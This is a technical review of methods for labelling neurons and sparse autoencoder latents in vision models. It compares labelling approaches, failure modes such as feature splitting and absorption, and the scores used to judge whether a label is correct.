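MILAN bases its labels on the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect on the top 100. The top 15 have about nine times as much effect as 15 random images, but they are too few to account for much of the total. The total may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because it ignores the direction of each change. Small changes on thousands of images add up even if they help the network as often as they harm it.

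A label can miss part of what a neuron responds to. Neuron 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations, which are far more common, include many dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods described this neuron only in terms of snow.

Sparse latents largely avoid this problem. Removing a latent changes nothing on images where it is zero, so its entire effect comes from the images that activate it. A latent active on 107 of the 50,000 validation images would have nearly all of its effect within CLIP-Dissect's top 100.

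### Formulas, ranges and weighted sums

Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their method starts with the ten concepts that have the highest IoU. It then combines each of them with other concepts using AND, OR and NOT, computes the IoU of every new formula, keeps the ten best and repeats. This beam search is necessary because there are too many formulas to try them all, as *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also points out. The 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used can fill three places in a formula in more than a billion ways.

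For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17.

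La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that a higher IoU doesn't necessarily mean a better description, because longer formulas can increase it artificially. Suppose a formula has an IoU of 0.059, and we use OR to add a concept that doesn't overlap the rest of the formula. The IoU rises if the neuron is active on more than 5.6% of the new concept's pixels. This is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, but few people would say that a neuron detects a concept when it is inactive on 94% of that concept's pixels.

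Mu and Andreas's manual inspection of 128 randomly chosen neurons is more informative. They judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 had a coherent theme, although for 28 of them the theme was not obvious from the words in the formula. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, which Broden has no word for. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic only because the vocabulary lacks the right word.

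These formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divide a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, from weakest to strongest, and search for a separate formula for each range. To make this search practical, they use the sizes and positions of a formula's concepts to estimate the highest IoU it could reach, and compute exact masks only for promising formulas. With five ranges and three concepts in each, a neuron's description contains 15 concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard to understand.

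Their own solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates P(c | x), the probability that image x shows concept c. A sparse regression finds concepts that help predict the neuron's activations. A search then adds these concepts one at a time, stopping at ten concepts or when another would barely improve the prediction. A version that uses dataset annotations instead of SigLIP describes neuron 136 with weights of 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled", among others. An image certain to show skis and none of the other concepts would have a predicted activation of 2.60.

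On new images, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of ResNet-50's last hidden layer, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single labels. The advantage remained when a model from a different family estimated the probabilities in the test. But a correlation of 0.38 means that even several concepts per neuron explain only about 14% of the variance in its activations. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones changed the network's loss only 7% less than fixing each neuron at its mean did.

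PRISM, by contrast, gives a unit several separate descriptions. This suits a neuron like 4e:55, because "cat faces" and "car fronts" are easier to read as two descriptions than as one formula. A reader still needs to know how often each description applies and at what activation strengths.

All of these repairs could also be applied to latents, with some limits. The logical formulas require segmentation masks, and Kopf and colleagues note that the formulas mainly suit convolutional neurons. They could label only latents that have an activation map. Weighted sums need only one activation per image, but a rare latent would provide few positive examples for the regression. The latent active on 107 images would provide about 75, because only 70% of images are used for fitting.

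### How clean are sparse latents?

If each latent responded to a single concept, none of these repairs would be necessary. The main evidence that latents come close is the image-similarity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, called the MonoSemanticity score. It rescales a unit's activations so that the weakest image has 0 and the strongest has 1, then takes a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

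MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

Here ãₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of images n and m. If three images have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0, only the pair formed by the first two images has any weight, so the score is that pair's similarity. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which must be a mistake because it could not produce the reported scores of 1.00.

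To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". People agreed with the score 79% of the time overall. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and more than 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. Agreement on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower than 79%, because most latents have low scores and the researchers deliberately included many pairs with large differences in score.

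The earlier comparison between neurons and latents used only the best unit of each kind. The average latent is much less clean. In CLIP's layer 22, Matryoshka latents averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on dictionary size, while the best scored between 0.83 and 1.00. In layer 11, the averages were only 0.03 to 0.06.

The neurons' scores averaged 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. When the researchers measured image similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the latents 0.52 to 0.63. A neuron's score is therefore probably just the average similarity of two random images.

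This is again because middling activations spread a neuron's weight over random pairs of images. If a neuron's rescaled activation is about 0.9 on its top 100 images and 0.5 on the rest of a set of 50,000, the pairs within the top 100 carry only about 0.001% of the total weight. If a latent is active on only 100 images, the pairs within those 100 carry all the weight. The comparison would be fairer if every unit's score were computed from its top 16 images, which are also the ones people saw in the study.

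This problem affects comparisons between latents less, and they show that cleaner latents come with poorer reconstruction. The table covers dictionaries on CLIP's final layer that differ only in how many latents are active per image. The last column is the share of the embeddings' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| Active latents per image | Mean score | Best score | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
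| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 74.9% |

A researcher can therefore get latents that are easier to label by accepting a dictionary that captures less of the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, say that nobody yet knows how to choose the best number of active latents. Their SAE varies the number by image, using six for one complex picture and two for a simple one.

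### Splitting, absorption and merging

A latent's label can be misleading even if its top images all look alike. Klotz and colleagues list three ways this can happen: splitting, absorption and merging.

Klotz and colleagues illustrate **feature splitting** with the annotation "striped belly", which a dictionary might divide between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Neither latent matches the annotation well, although together they capture it. A dictionary might also have latents for ten dog breeds and none for dogs in general. Labelling all ten "dog" would describe each too broadly.

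Splitting can improve the MonoSemanticity score, because images of a narrower concept are usually more alike. The score's developers trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals. The three latents in its smallest dictionary averaged 0.06, while those added in the last and largest step averaged 0.24. A latent for all birds could score lower than one for owls even if both labels were accurate.

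The same researchers compared the top 16 images of 12,278 latents and found that about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs of latents shared any image. Sets of 16 images picked at random from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would overlap in about 15,000 pairs. So little overlap doesn't rule out splitting, since separate latents for poodles and terriers would also have no top images in common.

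A two-dimensional example shows why training can favour **feature absorption**, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The first dimension stands for "dog" and the second for features specific to terriers, so a poodle is (1, 0) and a terrier is (1, 1). Both dictionaries below reconstruct these two vectors perfectly.

| Dictionary | Latent | Encoder row | Decoder vector | Activation on poodle | Activation on terrier |
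|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | Dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Without absorption | Terrier | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| With absorption | Dog | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption | Terrier | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

Without absorption, the terrier activates both latents, and their activations add up to 2. With absorption, it activates only one, at 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. TopK creates a similar incentive, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another that can reduce the reconstruction error.

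Suppose a probe set contains 1,000 pictures of dogs, of which 100 are terriers, and the "dog" latent is active on the other 900 and on nothing else. The label "dog" is wrong for every terrier, but a person or a captioning model would still choose it, because all of the latent's top images show dogs. The latent's decoder vector also points exactly towards "dog", and the overlap between the images that activate it and the images of dogs is high, at 900 / 1,000 = 0.9. Looking at more of the top images would not reveal the error, because terriers do not activate the latent. Finding it requires starting with images of dogs and checking which breeds fail to activate the latent.

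**Merging** occurs when one latent represents two concepts that often appear together. If surfboards nearly always appear with waves in the training images, training favors one latent for both over two, for the same reason as in the terrier example. That latent's top images would all show surfers, so it would have a high MonoSemanticity score. Both "surfboard" and "wave" would seem to fit, and only pictures of an empty sea or of a surfboard in a shop would show that neither label is quite right.

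The fixes developed for neuron labels are therefore still useful. In the example, the formula "dog AND NOT terrier" would match the absorbed latent's activations perfectly. To handle splitting, a method would have to do the reverse of PRISM and assign one concept to a group of latents.

### The same network with a different dictionary

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on a language model with different random seeds shared 30% of their latents. For SigLIP2, Papadimitriou and colleagues found much more stability among the most heavily used latents. Both studies compared decoder vectors, but two latents with nearly the same decoder vector can activate on different patches.

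Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what matched latents do to the network. For each combination of network, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their seed and sampled 128 latents from each. Li matched the latents of every two SAEs one to one by the similarity of their decoder vectors. The next step was to remove a latent's contribution from every token, run the rest of the network and record how the output changed, then do the same with its match. The error is

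ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change caused by removing the original latent, δ′ is the change caused by removing its match, and the sums run over images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

| Network and layer | Latents in dictionary | Matched pairs that pass | Latents that pass with all four other SAEs |
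|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 40.5% | not reported |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% | 57.5% |

Halving the dictionary for DINOv2's layer 11 raised the pass rate from 40.5% to 69.9%, although Li had developed the test on the larger one. Chance does not explain the passes, since none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when Li matched latents to an SAE with random decoder vectors, and none did when Li shuffled the matches.

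Similar decoder vectors are not enough for a pair to pass. Li shows that the error at the layer where the latents are removed is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If two latents are equally strong (r = 1) and point almost the same way (c = 0.95) but often activate on different tokens (ρ = 0.6), the error is 1 + 1 − 1.14 = 0.86, far above 0.25.

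Li tested whether the failures came from splitting, where several latents in one SAE represent what a single latent represents in another. To do this, Li replaced the match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. Among pairs with dissimilar encoder rows or decoder vectors, at most 11 passed in any of the three main settings, which had 544 to 2,048 such pairs each. Most of the unmatched latents had therefore not been split in a way that such a combination could undo.

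These SAEs were small by current standards, and Li trained each on only 4,000 images. The SAE for DINOv2's layer 6 was also not very sparse, with an average of 552 of its 6,144 latents active per token. Larger training sets and sparser codes might give more consistent dictionaries, so the pass rates may not be typical of all vision SAEs.

Li also checked whether matched latents keep their labels. Li named a latent after an object category if that category's masks covered at least half of the latent's activation on two separate sets of images. More than 90% of latents received no name. When both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. This suggests that a label can survive retraining even when the latent's effect on the network changes. But the named latents were the few with a clear link to one type of object, and the same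 latent could appear in several pairs.

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE for vision models in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable. It builds its decoder vectors from weighted averages of real activations, which restricts where they can point. But Li cites a 2026 analysis in which Brzozowski and Chung attribute the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialisation and the metric used to measure it. If they are right, a high stability score for such an SAE doesn't show that it has found the network's own features.

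### Publishing a list of labels

A label can describe a latent accurately even if no other SAE has a similar latent. This instability matters when someone uses the label to make a claim about the network, such as "CLIP has a feature for crashes". *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats latents only as candidate features, which may be unstable, split or mixed.

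A published list of labels should include the exact SAE weights and report the SAE's size, sparsity and training images, since changing any of these three can change which concepts get their own latent. Transferring a label to a retrained SAE would require matching the latents and then checking the label on new images, even if the matched latents have nearly parallel decoder vectors.

Researchers who trained several SAEs could also mark the labels whose latents recur. If the 33% for SigLIP applied to its whole dictionary, about 2,000 of the 6,144 latents would have matches with a similar effect in all four other SAEs. Claims about the network would be safest when based on these latents, provided their labels also passed a separate test.

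The absence of a label is even weaker evidence about a network. The network may represent terriers even if no latent has the label "terrier", because the SAE may have split them among several latents, merged them with something else or missed them in that training run. The same applies to the concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues found missing from their dictionary of 65,536 latents. Retraining the SAE with a few different seeds and repeating their count would show how many of those concepts are missing every time.

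## Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one

Researchers have judged labels by mask overlap, ratings from Mechanical Turk workers and similarity to class names, among other scores. These scores can give conflicting results because they penalise different mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of them and found that only five reliably penalise both overly broad and overly narrow labels.

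### Activations against concept labels

Their framework reduces an evaluation to two lists of numbers. The activation vector a holds the unit's activation on each probe image. The concept vector c holds a 1 for each image that shows the labelled concept and a 0 for each that does not, or a probability in between. A score is a function s(a, c). Mechanical Turk ratings fit this form, with workers supplying c for the top-activating images. Network Dissection also fits it, with pixels in place of images.

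Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN by comparing its labels with human descriptions. This kind of evaluation falls outside the framework because it does not use the units' activations. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it unreliable because many units have no single correct description. The high score of the constant label "depictions" supports their view.

The main example is a unit that activates only on pets. The probe set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that show the labelled concept. Precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit.

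| Label | Images showing it | Of these, images that activate the unit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", while precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others. (Some papers swap the names of recall and precision, because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept instead of treating the label as a prediction of the unit's activation.)

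### Deleting and adding labels

Two tests extend this example to other scores. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept vector and turns each 1 into a 0 with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test turns random 0s into 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

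The real units came from eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes, and output neurons of two language models. The table gives results for 11 of the 18 scores.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
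| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |

AUC is the chance that an image that activates the unit has a higher concept value than one that does not, with ties counting half. Inverse AUC is the chance that an image showing the concept activates the unit more than one without it. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on images without it. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

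Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on 20 of 10,000 images and 0 on the rest. The table compares the right label with one that covers only half of the 20 images and one that covers all 20 plus 20 wrong images. Accuracy is the share of images on which label and activation agree.

| Score | Right label (20 images) | Half missing (10 images) | Doubled (40 images) |
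|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AUC barely falls for the doubled label because that label wrongly includes only 20 of the 9,980 images that do not activate the latent. In the simulation, adding labels always lowered AUC by more than 0.001 for units active on 1% or 10% of inputs, but never by that much for units active on 0.1% or 0.01%. The choice of score therefore matters more for sparse latents than for most neurons.

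Errors in real labels are not random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer using real subclasses and superclasses of ImageNet categories. The five scores that had passed before passed again. AUC still failed, although it detected real superclasses better than random additions, falling for 52% of units with the superclasses and 17% with the random additions.

A score can also pass the test on average but fail it for individual neurons. In the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, IoU fell for only 56.8% of neurons when labels were missing, possibly because the threshold marked too few images as active. If a unit's 10 active images are all among the 100 that show a concept, the IoU is 10/100 = 0.10. After a random half of the labels are removed, 6 of the 10 active images may still have theirs, and the IoU rises to 6/54 = 0.11.

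In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose right label is known. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect result. The table shows results for a vision transformer's output layer, first with one unit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then with 400 more units for broader categories.

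| Score | Classes only | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Correlation, top and random images | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| AUC | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| Cosine | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 |

When the candidate labels are only class names, none is a broader version of another, and all of these scores look nearly perfect. Recall drops sharply once the candidates include "dog" as well as the names of breeds. A score's success on output neurons with only class names as candidates is therefore weak evidence that it will work for hidden units, where the candidates range from broad to specific. Averaged over all ten settings of this experiment, correlation did best (0.877) and recall was among the worst (0.672).

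### What ratings of top images leave out

Asking people whether a unit's top-activating images fit its label measures only recall. Researchers used this method to rate the labels of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, and participants used it to rate the names in Discover-then-Name. A low rating is good evidence against a label, but a label that is too broad can still get a high rating.

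This problem affects latents as much as neurons, and feature splitting makes it worse. Suppose ten latents each respond to a different breed, and each is active on 100 of the 1,000 dog pictures in the probe set. The label "dog" has a recall of 1 for each latent, and raters would accept it for all ten, but its precision and IoU are only 0.1.

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used a score that passed the tests. Cost is a major reason. Recall requires judgements only on the top images, whereas the other scores also require finding which of the remaining images show the concept, and most of those images don't. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest oversampling the highly activating images for judgement, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

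For example, a latent might be active on 100 of 10,000 images. Raters look at all 100 and find dogs in 95. They also look at 300 of the 9,900 inactive images and find dogs in 9, which suggests about 297 dogs among all the inactive images. As a predictor of when the latent is active, the label "dog" has a recall of 95% but an estimated precision of only 95 / (95 + 297) = 24%. The estimate is rough, since 6 or 12 dogs in the sample would give 32% or 19%, but "dog" is too broad at any of these precisions. The method works less well for rare concepts. If one inactive image in 1,000 shows the concept, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the precision would then appear to be 100%.

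Some of the automatic scores in earlier sections avoid the problem. Beattie and colleagues' average precision, for example, corresponds to what Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUPRC. Inverse AUPRC passed both tests on real units and failed in simulation only when the concept appeared in about half of all inputs, which would be very unusual for a sparse latent.

WPMI is the rule behind MILAN and one version of CLIP-Dissect. In the extra-labels test, the WPMI score fell for every unit in some settings and for none in others, depending partly on λ, the weight of the prior. When λ is small, WPMI barely penalises broad labels. Kulkarni and colleagues use a related score, SoftWPMI, to measure interpretability. It probably has the same weakness, since images that do not activate a latent have no direct effect on the score.

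### Cosine with annotations and with raw CLIP scores

Cosine similarity passed both tests and came second with known labels, but it was the worst of the four functions in CLIP-Dissect because the concept vectors were different. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests with true annotations, which are 0 for every image without the concept. CLIP-Dissect uses raw CLIP scores, which are rarely close to 0. A score might be 0.30 for an image that fits a word and 0.20 for one that does not, so the vectors for all words point in nearly the same direction.

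In this example with invented numbers, the unit responds slightly more to the first image than to the others. The right word scores highest on that image, but its scores vary across the rest, while a bland word scores almost the same on every image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Cosine with the unit | Correlation with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's activation | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
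| Right word | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.983 | 0.77 |
| Bland word | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.996 | −0.33 |

Cosine similarity gives the highest score to the bland word because that word's scores, like the unit's activations, are nearly constant. Correlation subtracts each list's mean before taking the cosine, so it compares only the variation and ranks the right word first.

Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrated a related failure by adding 1 to every activation of units trained to detect bird attributes. In their table, cosine's ability to pick out correct labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores' ability did not change. (Their text instead gives a fall from 0.99 to 0.01, which leads to the same conclusion.) The added constant has no functional importance in a network because the next layer can cancel it with its own offsets. They recommend correlation over cosine for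 this reason.

Sparse latents are less affected by this problem because they are exactly zero on most images. If the unit in the example were active only on the first image, the right word would have a cosine of 0.65 and the bland word 0.49. Correlation would still be safer because the offset in CLIP's scores remains.

### Images generated from the label

*CoSy* tests a label on new pictures. Kopf and colleagues score it in three steps:

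1. Give the label to an image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, as part of a prompt, and generate a set of images.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each generated image and on a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the data set on which the network was trained.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

They use two scores for the comparison. The first is the share of pairs, each with one generated image and one control image, in which the generated image activates the unit more. A value of 0.5 is chance. This is the inverse AUC of the previous tests, though Kopf and colleagues call it AUC. The second is a standardised form of the mean activation difference:

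(mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

A check of the procedure compared the true class name with a random one for 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers. True names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures of a class than to real ones, but the two ranges of activations overlapped heavily. The scores can therefore separate right labels from unrelated ones, but the check did not test how well they separate right labels from labels that are almost right.

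Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of six networks. INVERT, the only one not yet described, labels a neuron with the annotated class whose images the neuron best separates from all other images.

| Network | AUC: MILAN | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: INVERT | Difference: MILAN | Difference: CLIP-Dissect | Difference: INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
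| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

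INVERT has a built-in advantage on AUC because it chooses labels by maximising AUC on real images. CLIP-Dissect leads on the mean activation difference in five of the six networks, so neither method is clearly better. MILAN scores close to chance, partly because an image generator cannot reliably depict some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns". Its low scores therefore reflect both poor labels and poor generated images. In a separate comparison across the layers of a ResNet-18, every method generally scored lower in earlier layers, possibly because labels for simple patterns are also hard to depict.

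Both of *CoSy*'s scores fail the missing-labels test, so a label can score high even if it is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs and its label is "terrier", every generated terrier will activate it and the label will score as well as "dog". "Cat face" could also score very well for 4e:55, the neuron that also responds to car fronts. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that generated images supply only part of the concept vector, because control photographs count as not showing the concept even when they do. A score that ignores missing labels is reasonable for such data, but it should not be the only one. They suggest combining it with human ratings of top images, since the ratings penalise narrow labels and the generated images penalise broad ones.

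Both formulas would need care when applied to sparse latents. The published AUC counts a pair as a success only if the generated image has the higher activation, so a tie counts as a failure. Ties are rare for most neurons but common for latents. If a wrong label's images never activate a latent, the label's AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. If 45 of 50 images generated from a good label activate a rare latent, the label would score about 0.90, or 0.95 if ties counted as half. Average scores for neurons and latents are comparable only if ties count as half.

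The mean activation difference depends strongly on how rarely the latent is active. If a latent has an activation of 1 on every generated image and on 0.2% of control images, its score is about 22. If it were active on only 0.02% of control images, the score would be about 71 for an equally good label. If it were active on none, the standard deviation would be zero and the score undefined.

### Predicting activations from captions

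Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a score from research on language models to vision SAEs. The idea behind their autointerpretability score is that a good label should allow someone to predict where a latent will be active. It works in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
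3. Find the ten images on which the latent has the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions for five of them, with the latent's activation in each square rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and ask it what concept the latent represents.
4. Give the same or another language model this concept with the captions for the other five top images and five random images, and have it predict the activation in every square.
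5. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Average it over latents to score the whole SAE.

Using separate images for the explanation and the test improves on scores that reuse the same images, such as the mask overlaps of Zhang and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues showed that the captions matter by shuffling them among the squares as a control, which lowered the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01.

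Their user study is less conclusive. Sixteen people performed the same two tasks, looking at images instead of captions, for one latent that responds to branches and another that responds to water. The language model's scores for predicting each image's activations correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, but this covered only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers excluded six other images because the latent was inactive in every square, which leaves the score undefined.

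The language model predicted better than the participants did on average, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. But the study tested only two latents, both easy to name, so it cannot show whether the score ranks latents as people would, which is what matters for comparing dictionaries.

The main experiment covered 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image encoders and three data sets. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose active latents one at a time, scored highest. The table also gives the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's images are.

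| SAE type | Share of latents active | Autointerpretability score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are hardly sparse, so their low scores are weak evidence about SAEs in which well under 1% of latents are active.

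The two interpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with reconstruction quality, sparsity or dictionary geometry. The SAE with the highest autointerpretability score, a matching-pursuit SAE on DINOv2, had one of the lowest MonoSemanticity scores (0.001). Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these measures is enough on its own to show that a vision SAE is interpretable.

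That conclusion is sensible, but the missing correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The comparison uses averages for whole SAEs on different data sets. For all nine combinations of SAE type and encoder, the MonoSemanticity score was highest on a data set of only bird photographs, presumably because those pictures resemble one another whatever the latent does. Such differences between data sets could hide a tendency for both scores to rank the same latents within an SAE as easiest to interpret. Correlating the scores across the latents of one SAE would test this.

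The five top and five random images are also a form of top-and-random sampling, and correlation failed the extra-labels test with that sampling. Suppose a latent responds only to terriers but is labeled "dog", and 2% of the images in the collection show dogs. There is a 90% chance that none of the five random images shows a dog, and then "dog" predicts the activations as well as "terrier" would. The problem is smaller for very general labels on the bird photographs. If a latent responded only to red wings, the label "bird" would wrongly predict activity in all five random images.

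A low score may be due to the captions. LLaVA captions each 56-pixel-wide square without the rest of the picture, so it may omit what activates the latent. A latent for a whole scene, or one of DINO's "Elsewhere" latents, could have a good description that can't be inferred from captions of isolated squares. The score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, the average was 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model tested and 0.35 with the best one. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors accumulate across these steps and suggest that newer multimodal models could process the images directly.

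### Random dictionaries

A latent can have an accurate label without corresponding to a feature the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. Ordinary SAEs should clearly outperform these restricted ones on any evaluation that can show an SAE has found meaningful features.

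The experiments tested three restrictions on SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. A frozen decoder keeps its random vectors throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

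The interpretability test used one language model to describe each latent from the texts that activated it most. Another language model then used the description to decide which of 100 texts activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the best restricted ones. The restricted SAEs also scored close to the ordinary ones on finding latents that identify a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact in the model's output without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

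The interpretability result depends mainly on the soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can still change substantially during training. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore move a decoder vector a long way towards a real feature while staying within the 0.8 limit, and the encoder was trained as usual.

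The frozen encoder is a better control for labels, since its random rows largely determine which texts activate each latent. Only about 30% of its latents had an accuracy above 0.7. That is far worse than an ordinary SAE, but many nearly arbitrary directions still had a label that predicted their activations fairly well. The scoring method may also make the SAEs look more alike than they are, because the inactive texts were random and a description that was much too broad could still separate them from the active ones.

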